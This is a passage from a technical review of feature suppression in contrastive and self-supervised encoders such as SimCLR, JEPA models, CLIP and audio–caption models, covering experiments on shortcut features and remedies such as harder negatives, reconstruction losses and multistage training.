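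The SimCLR encoder probably recorded roughly where both moving dots started but failed to follow the one whose movements it was given. Its error for the unpredictable dot was 0.193, close to the supervised network's 0.180, which is roughly the best possible from the first frame. Sobal and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that SimCLR's loss also led the encoder to ignore the moving dots.

### Slow features in newer models

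SIGReg hasn't removed this problem. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel, a JEPA that uses SIGReg, on simple simulated games. Their version of Pong has six state variables and the embedding has 192 numbers, so lack of room can't explain a missing feature. They used large nonlinear readouts, which rules out features being present but hard to read linearly. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

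| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| SIGReg, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| SIGReg, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SIGReg over time as well, tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With default settings, the encoder kept the slowly changing score but lost information about the ball and bats that could be read from its output before training. Tuning the settings mostly fixed this in Pong but not in a golf game, where the errors for the moving ball and obstacles stayed above 0.9.

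The last row helps explain the failure. LeWorldModel applies SIGReg across videos, and a score or background that differs between videos can supply the required variation even if it hardly changes within one. Applying SIGReg to all frames together strengthens the training signal for representing movement. In the golf game, this version still had an average error of 0.299 after tuning, compared with 0.061 for MotionJEPA, which also trains the network to predict the differences between frames.

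In a third game, the encoder first learned the position of a jumping dinosaur and then lost it. The readout error fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and returned to 1.0 by 20,000. This change was not visible in the training loss. Balestriero and LeCun reported that LeJEPA's training loss closely tracks readout accuracy on ImageNet, but this relationship evidently doesn't hold for every feature or dataset.

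These readouts don't measure how many dimensions the embeddings fill. Since SIGReg can miss a good deal of collapse, the Pong model may have had both collapse and feature suppression.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, offer a theory of which features fill the embedding. In their analysis of an ideally trained JEPA, the regulariser fixes how much information the embedding holds, and the prediction loss determines what that information is about. Among the sets of features that fit, training selects the set S whose present values $Y_t(S)$ reveal the most about their own next values:

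$$\max_{S}\ I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

A fixed background scores well because it predicts itself perfectly. An unpredictable feature can also be encoded if it helps predict other features. One experiment tested this by using SIGReg to train encoders with only three outputs on frames containing two photographs and a traffic light that changed colour at random. At every step, one photograph was replaced. The more often the light's colour determined which photograph was replaced, the better a readout could recover that colour.

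Another experiment in the same paper used two pairs of photographs. In each pair, the photograph in one position could be copied to the other position in the next frame. Making copying more likely in one pair improved the encoding of that pair and worsened the encoding of the other, which still behaved as before. The regulariser and the number of outputs stayed the same, so neither can explain these changes. The theory fits Pong less well because it relies on features competing for limited space, and Pong's six variables should fit easily into 192 numbers.

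### A hidden preference for even clusters

Pressure to fill the representation space can itself suppress a useful feature. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proves that a simplified VICReg loss, with most of its weight on matching views, is a form of K-means clustering. K-means works best when clusters are about equally large, and it can split data along the wrong feature when they aren't. The paper extends this result to SimCLR under further assumptions. It also proves similar results for SwAV and for MSN, which matches the cluster assignments of partly hidden and complete views.

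They tested this preference by changing only how images were grouped into batches. In balanced training, each batch contained equal numbers of images from 960 ImageNet classes. In imbalanced training, each batch contained images from only eight classes for SimCLR and two for VICReg and MSN. Every image was equally likely to appear under both schemes. The table shows how imbalanced batches changed performance, in percentage points for the first two columns. The last column gives results from a test of judging distances in rendered scenes.

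| Method | ImageNet classes | CIFAR-100 classes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −10.2 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −13.2 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −12.0 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Masked autoencoder | −0.1 | +2.5 | 0.0 |

The first three methods lost much of their ability to recognise classes but could judge distance about as well as before. In a batch of 1,024 images from two classes, the encoder can use class only to split the images into two halves. To spread them further, it has to use features that vary within a class. This resembles Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2, in which a feature shared by all the negatives is suppressed.

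The experiment is persuasive evidence for the cause because the images and their overall frequencies didn't change. It is less informative about the size of the effect in ordinary training, where batches rarely contain only two classes.

A masked autoencoder hides parts of an image and reconstructs their pixels, whereas data2vec predicts representations of the hidden parts. Both were nearly unaffected, so stability here did not require reconstructing pixels. Neither method has a term that spreads out the embeddings of a batch, but BYOL also lacks one and still suppresses features, so removing that term solves only part of the problem.

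### What reconstruction protects and what it costs

The RandBit results are better evidence for reconstruction. The added bits barely affected Chen and colleagues' variational autoencoder, although it was the same size as the contrastive models.

A likely reason is that reconstruction errors add up over pixels, so leaving out the digit still adds as much error as before, even once the model can reproduce the added bits. But with InfoNCE, learning the digit barely lowers the loss once the model has learned fifteen shared bits. Reconstruction also did well in the moving-dot experiments, locating the dot against all but the brightest fixed backgrounds. In the three-dot test, it captured both the stationary dot and the one with known movements.

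Reconstruction also forces the model to reproduce details that no later task needs. When pixel noise changed at every frame, Sobal and colleagues' reconstruction model did much worse unless they retuned it for the noise, while the VICReg and SimCLR versions needed no retuning. Reconstruction models can also miss small objects. If a ball covers 8 of 10,000 pixels, leaving it out adds little to the total error, no matter how important the ball is to the game.

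Something like this may happen in models that generate video frames. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five game-playing agents' world models, which predict what the screen will show next. A separately trained controller played Pong inside each model, and the generated frames repeatedly showed errors in the ball's visibility and motion. The researchers judged these errors by eye and used one training run per agent, so the result doesn't establish that the pixel loss caused them. All five agents still played the real game about as well as their original developers reported.

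## Whether suppression matters in real data

Most of the evidence for feature suppression comes from images that researchers altered, for example by pasting digits onto photographs. Encoders trained on ordinary photographs, captions and recordings also miss features, but competition from an easier feature is only one possible reason. The two halves of a positive pair may not share the feature, as when a caption leaves it out, or augmentation may have removed it. In either case, even an ideal encoder would drop it. The encoder may also hold the feature in a form that the test can't detect.

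A study can separate these causes by removing the suspected competing feature while keeping the unlearned feature in both views. If the encoder then learns that feature, competition was the cause. This is difficult with natural data because researchers usually can't remove one feature at a time.

### Lens distortion

Photographs can contain shortcuts that nobody added. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network without labels on pairs of patches from the same photograph. The second patch came from one of eight positions around the first, and the network had to predict which. They expected it to learn about objects, because anyone who recognises a cat's ear and a cat's mouth knows which belongs above the other. To stop the network from following lines and textures from one patch to the next, they left a gap of about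 half a patch between them and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

The network still found a shortcut in chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green channel is shrunk towards the centre of the image relative to red and blue. The separation between green and magenta therefore indicates where in the frame a patch came from. The network can use this to predict how two patches are arranged without recognising anything in them. The researchers noticed the problem when patches from the same part of different photographs had similar representations, regardless of their content.

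They then trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates in the frame. On the 10% of images where it did best, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best images overstates the network's accuracy, but removing the green–magenta differences raised the error to 0.321, so the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

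With the colour cue from lens distortion blocked, pre-training on patches raised an object detector's mean average precision from 39.8% to 46.3%, compared with 54.2% for a detector pre-trained with ImageNet labels. The network could exploit the distortion, but it still learned useful features when the cue was blocked. These results don't measure how much object information the network failed to learn when the cue was available.

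The related task of putting shuffled tiles of a photograph back in order had the same weakness. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) lists chromatic aberration as a possible shortcut for its network, and one remedy was to train on both colour and greyscale images. Aberration differs between lenses, as *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out, so it is an imperfect cue.

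None of these tasks is contrastive. SimCLR's two crops usually come from different parts of the frame, so a cue to position would probably help SimCLR less. The closest natural equivalent there is the colour shortcut.

### Marks shared by images and captions

Researchers also use contrastive learning to match images with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–caption pairs. One encoder embeds the image and another embeds the caption. The matching caption is the positive, and the captions of other images are negatives.

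Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested whether an easy shared feature would displace the content of real photographs and captions. They gave every photograph in Flickr30k and MS-COCO its own number, which they wrote in MNIST digits across the top of the photograph and added to the end of each of its five captions. They added these marks after augmentation, so augmentation couldn't remove them. They fine-tuned CLIP on the marked pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

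The score is the sum of six percentages: how often the right caption is among the top 1, 5 or 10 results for an image, and how often the right image is among the top 1, 5 or 10 results for a caption. The maximum is 600, and both models reached it when the test pairs had marks. The table shows scores on test pairs without marks, with remedies added in the last two columns.

| Model and data | Trained without marks | Trained with marks | Marks and caption reconstruction | Marks and feature modification |
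|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

After training with marks, VSE++ did about as badly as random guessing. CLIP scored lower than it had before fine-tuning, so it lost or stopped using features it already had.

In a control experiment, only the images or only the captions had marks, so the marks couldn't help with matching. CLIP's score didn't fall, and VSE++'s fell slightly when the marks were on the captions. The marks therefore hid little of the content, and the captions still described the photographs, which is good evidence of suppression by a competing feature. As in RandBit, the damage grew with the number of bits in the mark, and giving every pair the same mark didn't harm CLIP.

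Bleeker and colleagues also argue that contrastive training loses features even when no marks are added. One caption of a photograph may mention that a car is red, and another that it is on a street. They conclude that an encoder trained to match one caption at a time never captures everything the captions mention. Their proof assumes that the encoder keeps only what the image shares with the current caption, which InfoNCE doesn't require. The experiment doesn't test their conclusion, because every caption of a photograph had the same mark.

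Caption reconstruction trains a decoder to predict, from each caption's embedding, the embedding that a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, gives the same caption. The decoder can't do this if the caption encoder records only the number. Reconstruction raised VSE++'s score by 271 points on marked data but only about 11 on unmarked Flickr30k, so most of the gain on marked data came from countering the marks rather than from Sentence-BERT's knowledge of language.

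The other remedy, Robinson and colleagues' implicit feature modification, weakens whichever features the encoder is using to tell positives from negatives. It helped CLIP but not VSE++, perhaps because CLIP already had other features it could use. Neither remedy brought scores back to the level reached with unmarked data.

### Words printed in images

The added numbers are an extreme case because they identify every pair. In natural images, a similar feature is printed text that the caption repeats, such as the title on a book cover. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image–caption pairs from the web. The software found text in 54.6% of the images, and about a third of all images contained at least one printed word that also appeared in the caption. LAION's creators had kept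 only pairs that CLIP scored as similar, and this filtering may have raised both figures by favoring images that contain words from their captions.

For images containing text, the average similarity between CLIP's image and caption embeddings was 0.336. Painting over the text lowered it to 0.297, while painting over randomly placed areas lowered it only to 0.326. This shows that CLIP uses printed words, as expected when captions contain them, but not that it overlooks the objects.

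Lin and colleagues also trained CLIP models on subsets of LAION chosen for captions that repeat text printed in the images. These models learned to spot words but lost most of their ability to handle new tasks without further training. Suppression could explain this, but so could captions that describe nothing except the text.

To see how common such captions are, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand.

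| What matches the caption | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text present | 46.7 |
| The picture, with unrelated text present | 9.8 |
| Both the picture and its text | 19.1 |
| Only the text | 20.7 |
| Nothing | 3.7 |

Printed words can compete with visual features only in the 19.1% of image-caption pairs where both match the caption. In the 20.7% where only the words match, training on the caption doesn't reward the encoder for learning what else the image shows.

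In training experiments, Maini and colleagues found that images whose printed text and visual features both matched the caption were nearly as useful as images where only the visual features matched. Images where only the text matched did as much harm as mislabelled ones. If printed words had suppressed visual features, the images where both matched should have been noticeably less useful than those with matching visual features alone. A likely reason they weren't is that reading solves only part of the training task, and the other images still require visual features.

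The T-MARS filter paints over any text in an image and uses CLIP to measure how well the rest matches the caption. It discards the worst-matching half of the pairs, and the model trains on the original images from the other half. With a pool of 64 million pairs, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 26.3% to 32.5%, without any training on ImageNet labels. Discarding half of the pairs by their ordinary CLIP score gave 25.7%. Because T-MARS keeps pairs where both the text in the image and the rest of the picture match the caption, the gain probably comes mainly from removing captions that don't describe the picture.

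### Images that CLIP embeds almost alike

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for features that CLIP misses in unaltered images. They searched for pairs of images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on images alone. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

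People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images and often use CLIP's image encoder, got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested, all from 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that.

Tong and colleagues also sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested whether CLIP models could match images with short descriptions. OpenAI's standard model matched 19.3% of the pairs, and the largest model, with about twelve times as many parameters, matched 33.3%. Larger models and more data clearly helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object.

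Each kind had only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues tested the same OpenAI model and got a similar average (20.0%), but different scores on orientation (26.7% instead of 13.3%) and colour (40.0% instead of 53.3%). The overall weakness is therefore better established than the differences between kinds.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these failures as feature suppression, but there could be other causes. Captions probably seldom mention which way a dog is facing, in which case the image and caption don't share that feature. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) suggests that CLIP confuses artistic styles for a similar reason, because captions often emphasise content over style, but doesn't test this. Mirroring images during augmentation would also remove information about direction. Comparing trained models can't show which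 of these causes is responsible.

Using DINOv2 as the reference also limits the search to features that DINOv2 captures. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) finds that CLIP groups photographs of dogs mainly by posture, while DINOv2 groups them by breed. A search with CLIP as the reference would presumably find images that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP doesn't.

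### Missing or hard to read

Some features that CLIP seems to lack are present in its encoder. For each image, the encoder produces 576 patch vectors and one summary vector, and CLIP compares only the summary with the caption. LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model, instead uses the patch vectors from the same frozen encoder. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested both models on pairs of photographs showing one object to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both photographs in a pair to the right captions 1.9% of the time, compared with 93.2% for LLaVA-1.5. CLIP scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually chose the same caption for both photographs.

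LLaVA-1.5 scored 8.7% when retrained to use only the summary vector, and 68.9% when retrained in the same way with the patch vectors. The encoder's patch vectors therefore hold information about position that the model can't recover from the summary. On the image pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0% and CLIP 14.0%, so the patch vectors help there too, though much less. As with SimCLR's projection head, whether CLIP has suppressed a feature depends on which layer is examined.

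The contrastive loss itself doesn't seem to prevent an embedding from recording position. Li, Koh and Du fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with a contrastive loss to produce a single embedding for each image. The model scored 95.1% on the left–right test when the prompt included a question about the image and 0% when it didn't.

An image embedding can contain information that matching it to captions doesn't reveal. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP rendered scenes of two objects and had it choose between the correct caption and one with the colours or other attributes swapped. On three datasets, it was right 50% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing. But a linear readout from the image embedding identified the attribute of a given object with 95% to 99% accuracy, even for combinations that weren't in its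 training data.

Accuracy was only 66% with an encoder trained to record which attributes were present but not which object had them. The readout's success therefore probably depended on information about which attribute belonged to which object. A linear adjustment to the caption embeddings also improved CLIP's matching, so much of the problem lay in how the image and caption embeddings were aligned.

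A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so two embeddings this similar could still have a small but consistent difference that a linear readout could detect. The image pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* show a practical weakness in CLIP, but they don't establish that its embeddings lack the features that distinguish the paired images.

### Emotion in recordings of speech

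Tonmoy's *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* comes closer to separating the causes on natural data. He trained an audio encoder to match recordings with their captions, embedded by a frozen model. Adding a large set of spoken words and read speech to the training data raised keyword recognition from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered emotion recognition from 34.8% to 21.1%. Both tests matched recordings to class names.

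He then fine-tuned the encoder on two other datasets with the same settings. CREMA-D has 7,442 clips in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences with six emotions. The other dataset has 29,428 clips from general sound collections, with captions that mention an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. The table shows the results after about 2.6 passes through each dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Keyword accuracy (%) | Emotion accuracy (%) |
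|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 21.1 |
| CREMA-D | 84.5 | 50.8 |
| General clips | 92.9 | 21.0 |

The captions of the general clips mention vocal emotion, so the failure can't be due to emotion missing from the pairing. Augmentation is also an unlikely cause, because the settings were the same. Tonmoy attributes the failure to competition. If a caption mentions a man yelling near some ducks, the encoder can match it to its clip by the ducks and ignore how the man sounds. In CREMA-D, many captions contain the same sentence, so the encoder needs the emotion to tell them apart.

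The CREMA-D result is weak evidence by itself. It comes from a single run, and the emotion test also consists of actors speaking fixed sentences, so the encoder may have partly adapted to that kind of recording.

Tonmoy's stronger test kept the general clips but replaced their 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the tone of voice. Averaged over three runs, emotion accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.0%, while keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. On a separate set of improvised speech, emotion accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

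The encoder learned the neglected feature once the competing features were removed, as also happened when Tian and colleagues stopped two views from sharing a background. But the new captions also describe emotion more uniformly, in words that may be closer to the names used in the test. Deleting only the scene descriptions from the original captions would be a cleaner experiment.

Tonmoy attributes the improvement to exact duplicates among the captions, since grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch didn't help. But a model can't learn emotion directly from duplicates, because nothing in a recording can distinguish two identical captions. A more plausible explanation is that the remaining differences between captions are about emotion.

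As with CLIP, matching recordings to class names may miss information that the embedding contains. Using all 2,048 of the embedding's numbers, instead of the usual 1,024, closed only 18% of the gap in emotion accuracy between the encoders trained with and without the added speech. A linear readout of emotion from the audio embeddings would show more directly whether the added speech removed the emotion information or only made it harder to match with words.

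## Which remedies work, and what they show about the cause

Tonmoy improved emotion recognition by removing the competing descriptions from his captions, but he already knew that emotion was the feature his encoder lacked. Other researchers have changed the training itself, sometimes in ways that don't require knowing which feature is missing. Their results also help test the explanations for suppression. If a change recovers a feature without using labels, the network was capable of learning it, so the earlier failure must have had another cause.

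### Making the comparisons harder

An encoder that relies on colour can easily reject negatives of a different colour. Robinson and colleagues gave such easy negatives less weight, either by lowering the temperature or by sampling negatives similar to the anchor more often. A parameter β controls how strongly the sampling favours similar negatives.

Encoders trained on Trifeature at a high temperature or a small β gave a good readout of colour but a poor readout of shape and texture. A low temperature or a large β reversed this pattern. The augmentations and network type stayed the same, so neither alone can determine which features an encoder learns. The trade-off also fits Proposition 2, under which an optimal encoder suppresses any feature that the anchor shares with all its candidates.

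The trade-off may not be general, however. When Zhang and colleagues trained SimCLR on Trifeature, the colour readout stayed at 100% at all three temperatures they tried. The shape readout was highest at τ = 0.25, where it reached 81%, compared with 66% at τ = 0.1 and 44% at τ = 0.5. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that they resampled to make black hair, smiling and gender independent, τ = 0.1 gave the best readout for all three attributes.

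The best temperature therefore depends on the dataset, and finding it this way requires labels for the features of interest, because the contrastive loss does not reliably indicate whether the model has learned them.

### Shifting the embeddings

Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid the trade-off. It computes the loss once as usual and once after shifting the embeddings of the positive and the negatives in the directions that raise the loss most. Training then minimises the average of the two losses. This is meant to weaken the features the encoder already uses, so that it has to learn others.

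Let $v$, $v^{+}$ and $v_i^{-}$ be the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negatives, all of length 1. Each shift may have a length of at most ε. The worst-case shifts follow in four steps:

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to a negative's embedding is $(p_i/\tau)\,v$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to that negative. For the positive, it is $-\big((1-p^{+})/\tau\big)\,v$.
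2. These gradients always lie along the anchor's embedding, wherever the other embeddings are. The worst shift is therefore a straight line, which takes $v_i^{-}$ to $v_i^{-}+\varepsilon v$ and $v^{+}$ to $v^{+}-\varepsilon v$.
3. Since $v$ has length 1, the shift raises each negative's similarity to the anchor by exactly ε and lowers the positive's by ε.
4. InfoNCE divides similarities by τ to get the logits (the exponents in its formula), so each logit changes by ε/τ.

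The shifted loss is

$$\ell_{\varepsilon} = -\log \frac{e^{(s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{(s_i^{-}+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

The program can compute this from similarities it already has, so the method adds almost no cost.

In the earlier example at τ = 0.1, the positive has a similarity of 0.8 and the closest negative has 0.6. With ε = 0.1, both become 0.7. The probability of the positive falls from 88.0% to 49.8%, and the loss rises from 0.128 to 0.697. The encoder had nearly solved the task, but further learning can now reduce the loss much more.

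Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\varepsilon/\tau}$ gives another way to understand the method:

$$\ell_{\varepsilon} = -\log \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau} + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_{i} e^{s_i^{-}/\tau}}$$

The shift has the same effect on the loss as repeating every negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.5 at τ = 0.5, but about 55 at τ = 0.05. The negatives keep the same weights relative to each other, so the shifted loss doesn't favor any feature. It mainly delays saturation, much as a larger batch would. By the earlier rough calculation, each doubling of the batch makes room for one more shared bit, so even a factor of 55 makes room for only about six.

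If this reading is right, the method should help when the easy feature has few values and fail when that feature identifies almost every image. The results mostly fit. On Trifeature, which has only ten colours, Robinson and colleagues report better readouts for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures they tried. Zhang and colleagues separately found that the method raised the shape readout from 81% to 99%. But on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added handwritten digit, it lowered the readout for the photographed object from 29% to 11%. It also failed to restore the performance of VSE++ in Bleeker and colleagues' experiments, where every image–caption pair had its own number.

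The gains were small on ordinary photographs. Robinson and colleagues applied the method to MoCo-v2 and trained on ImageNet-100. Average readout accuracy over five runs rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with ε = 0.05 and to 80.7% with ε = 0.2. The larger gain is well above the variation between runs, but it doesn't show that the encoder recovered a suppressed feature.

Robinson and colleagues also tested the method on lung scans of people in a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With ε = 0.1, the R² for predicting one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, and for another from 0.661 to 0.691. Accuracy in predicting ratings of emphysema and breathlessness changed much less. For breathlessness, the best setting raised it from 50.4% to 50.6%. No single value of ε improved every outcome, and they acknowledge that some of the gains aren't statistically significant.

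### Predicting the input

Li and colleagues add a second task that the encoder can't do well if it ignores a large part of the image. In their method, predictive contrastive learning, the program hides random patches of an image and passes the rest through the encoder. A decoder restores the complete image from the encoder's output. The prediction loss is the squared difference between the restored image and the original. The encoder trains first on this task alone, then on the sum of the contrastive loss and ten times the prediction loss. The decoder is only needed during training.

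The results on Colorful-Moving-MNIST are among the clearest for any remedy. The method's contrastive part follows MoCo, so MoCo is the fairest comparison. Adding prediction raised the digit readout from 15.7% to 88.3% and lowered the background readout only from 48.5% to 46.5%.

The gains were smaller on FairFace, a set of face photographs. Gender accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.2% and age accuracy from 44.5% to 50.0%, while ethnicity accuracy fell from 61.9% to 61.2%. MoCo alone had done only about two points better on age and gender than a network trained solely on ethnicity labels, which suggests that MoCo had learned little about age or gender beyond what overlaps with ethnicity.

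Li and colleagues also removed augmentations from ImageNet training one after another. The table gives readout accuracy in per cent.

| Augmentations | Prediction only | SimCLR | MoCo | Prediction and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.7 | 67.9 | 71.1 | 71.0 |
| No colour distortion | 43.5 | 45.7 | 60.4 | 65.9 |
| Crops only | 42.7 | 40.3 | 59.0 | 64.1 |

Prediction adds more than five points to MoCo's accuracy without colour distortion, but nothing when colour distortion has already made colour less useful for matching views. This supports the view that the choice of augmentations can cause suppression, and shows that suppression can be reduced without changing them. But prediction recovers less than half of the accuracy MoCo loses when crops are the only augmentation. Either prediction only partly prevents suppression, or the other augmentations also help in different ways.

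Li and colleagues argue that the prediction loss works by pushing the encoder away from points where contrastive training gets stuck. The experiments don't test this directly. The prediction loss would also favour an encoder that keeps the digit if the contrastive loss didn't depend on whether the digit was kept, as in Proposition 1, or if it were nearly saturated. A more informative experiment would switch off the prediction loss once the encoder had learned the digits, then continue contrastive training. If the digit readout stayed high, the contrastive loss would evidently be compatible with the feature, and the problem would be reaching such a solution. If the readout fell, contrastive training would be removing the feature.

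The practical benefit also depends on whether engineers freeze the encoder or fine-tune it. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder with digit labels, MoCo reached 92.7% and their method 93.3%. With enough labels, fine-tuning can recover almost all of what the first stage of training missed.

### Training in stages

Harder negatives can teach an encoder a new feature at the expense of an old one. Zhang and colleagues accept this and keep several encoders. Their method, multistage contrastive learning, has five steps:

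1. Train an encoder in the ordinary way.
2. Use K-means to sort its representations of the training images into K clusters.
3. Train another encoder, using as negatives only images from the anchor's own cluster.
4. Cluster the new representations and repeat. Negatives must now match the anchor's cluster in every earlier stage.
5. Join the outputs of all the encoders end to end to form the final representation.

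If the first encoder groups images by colour, the second has to tell images of similar colour apart, so it must use other features. Each stage splits the data into smaller groups, and each group must contain enough images to fill a batch. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that $K^N \le M/b$, where K is the number of clusters, N the number of stages, M the number of images and b the batch size. For example, with five clusters, three stages and a dataset of 50,000 images, a batch could contain at most 400 images.

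They compared their method with SimCLR and three other remedies. Temperature schedules, from Kukleva and colleagues, vary the temperature during training. Feature dropout, from Tamkin and colleagues, alters the input images to disrupt features the encoder already uses. The table gives readout accuracy in per cent.

| Feature | SimCLR | Implicit feature modification | Temperature schedule | Feature dropout | Multistage |
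|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature shape | 81 | 99 | 93 | 75 | 100 |
| Trifeature texture | 99 | 99 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Trifeature colour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| CelebA black hair | 84 | 82 | 62 | 81 | 85 |
| CelebA smiling | 75 | 70 | 65 | 89 | 79 |
| CelebA gender | 94 | 93 | 87 | 94 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 object | 29 | 11 | 9 | 78 | 87 |
| Digit added to CIFAR-10 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
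| Average | 83 | 82 | 77 | 82 | 93 |

Multistage training is the only remedy here that never scores below SimCLR. Feature dropout also recovers most of the CIFAR-10 objects and does best on smiling, but it loses more than 20 points on texture and colour.

The comparison favours the multistage method because it trained three encoders for 200 epochs each, while SimCLR and most of the other methods trained one for 200 epochs. Three ordinary SimCLR encoders joined together would have been a fairer baseline. That baseline might match the gains of one to four points on CelebA, but probably not the rise from 29% to 87% on CIFAR-10 objects, since each of the three encoders would likely ignore the photograph.

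In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed more directly how the encoders change by running up to seven stages on the CIFAR-10 images with added digits, using only two clusters per stage. The encoders kept favouring the digit until stage 5, when the object readout rose abruptly and the digit readout dropped. Separating ten digits takes at least four two-way splits, so the change came only once the earlier clusters could have determined the digit's class, as expected from Proposition 2. The joined representation kept the digit because it included the earlier encoders.

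This result is also good evidence that competition caused the suppression, since only the choice of negatives changed and the added digits and augmentations were still there. It doesn't show whether the competition works through saturation or through a preference for easy features, because fixing the digit's class makes the digit less useful under both explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to OpenAI's CLIP, training three further versions of its image encoder on about 12 million image–caption pairs while keeping the text encoder fixed. Accuracy on the image pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?* rose from 20.0% to 32.6% (from 27 to 44 of the 135 pairs). The first new version reached 29.6% by itself. Some of this gain may come from the extra training data, and a version trained on the same data with ordinary negatives would have shown how much. Accuracy on orientation fell from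 four of fifteen pairs to one, so joining the encoders doesn't always preserve what the original could do.

### Adding labels

Labels can tell the network directly which feature to keep. Xue and colleagues combine the supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsupervised}}$$

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to Robinson and colleagues' parameter. Their linear model shows why this helps. The unsupervised spectral loss values all features equally. In the supervised loss, however, positive pairs always agree on class but agree on an unrelated feature only by chance. The best an output can do under the joint loss is therefore

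$$\text{class: } -1 \qquad\qquad \text{unrelated feature: } -(1-\beta)^2$$

With β = 0.5, the class feature lowers the loss by 1 and any unrelated feature by only 0.25, so every encoder that minimises the loss keeps the class feature, even if its variance is low. If training finds the solution with the smallest weights, the remaining outputs still go to the features with the highest variance, so a hard feature without labels can be lost if its variance is too low. Xue and colleagues prove that this solution keeps both the class and the subclass when the subclass has enough variance to get one of those outputs.

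On MNIST images with added random bits, the joint loss raised digit accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. This shows that the encoder could represent the digits, but the gain is unsurprising because the training used digit labels. Supervised contrastive training alone might have done as well or better.

Their experiment on CIFAR-100 with added bits is more useful for judging what happens to other features. The labels covered only the 20 broad classes.

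| Loss | Broad classes (%) | Finer classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.1 | 28.1 |
| Unsupervised | 52.3 | 34.1 |
| Joint, β = 0.8 | 63.9 | 35.7 |

The joint loss adds almost 12 points over the unsupervised loss on the labelled classes but less than two on the finer ones, so labels mostly help the model learn the feature they describe. Xue and colleagues don't report how the benefit changes when only some of the images have labels, as is usual in practice.

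### Comparing variation between images and between views

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, define suppression relative to a list of target features chosen before looking at the encoder. For a target $h_j$, they measure the error of the best linear readout from the representation $f$:

$$e_j(f) = \inf_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_j(X) - a^{\top}(f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X))\big)^2\Big]$$

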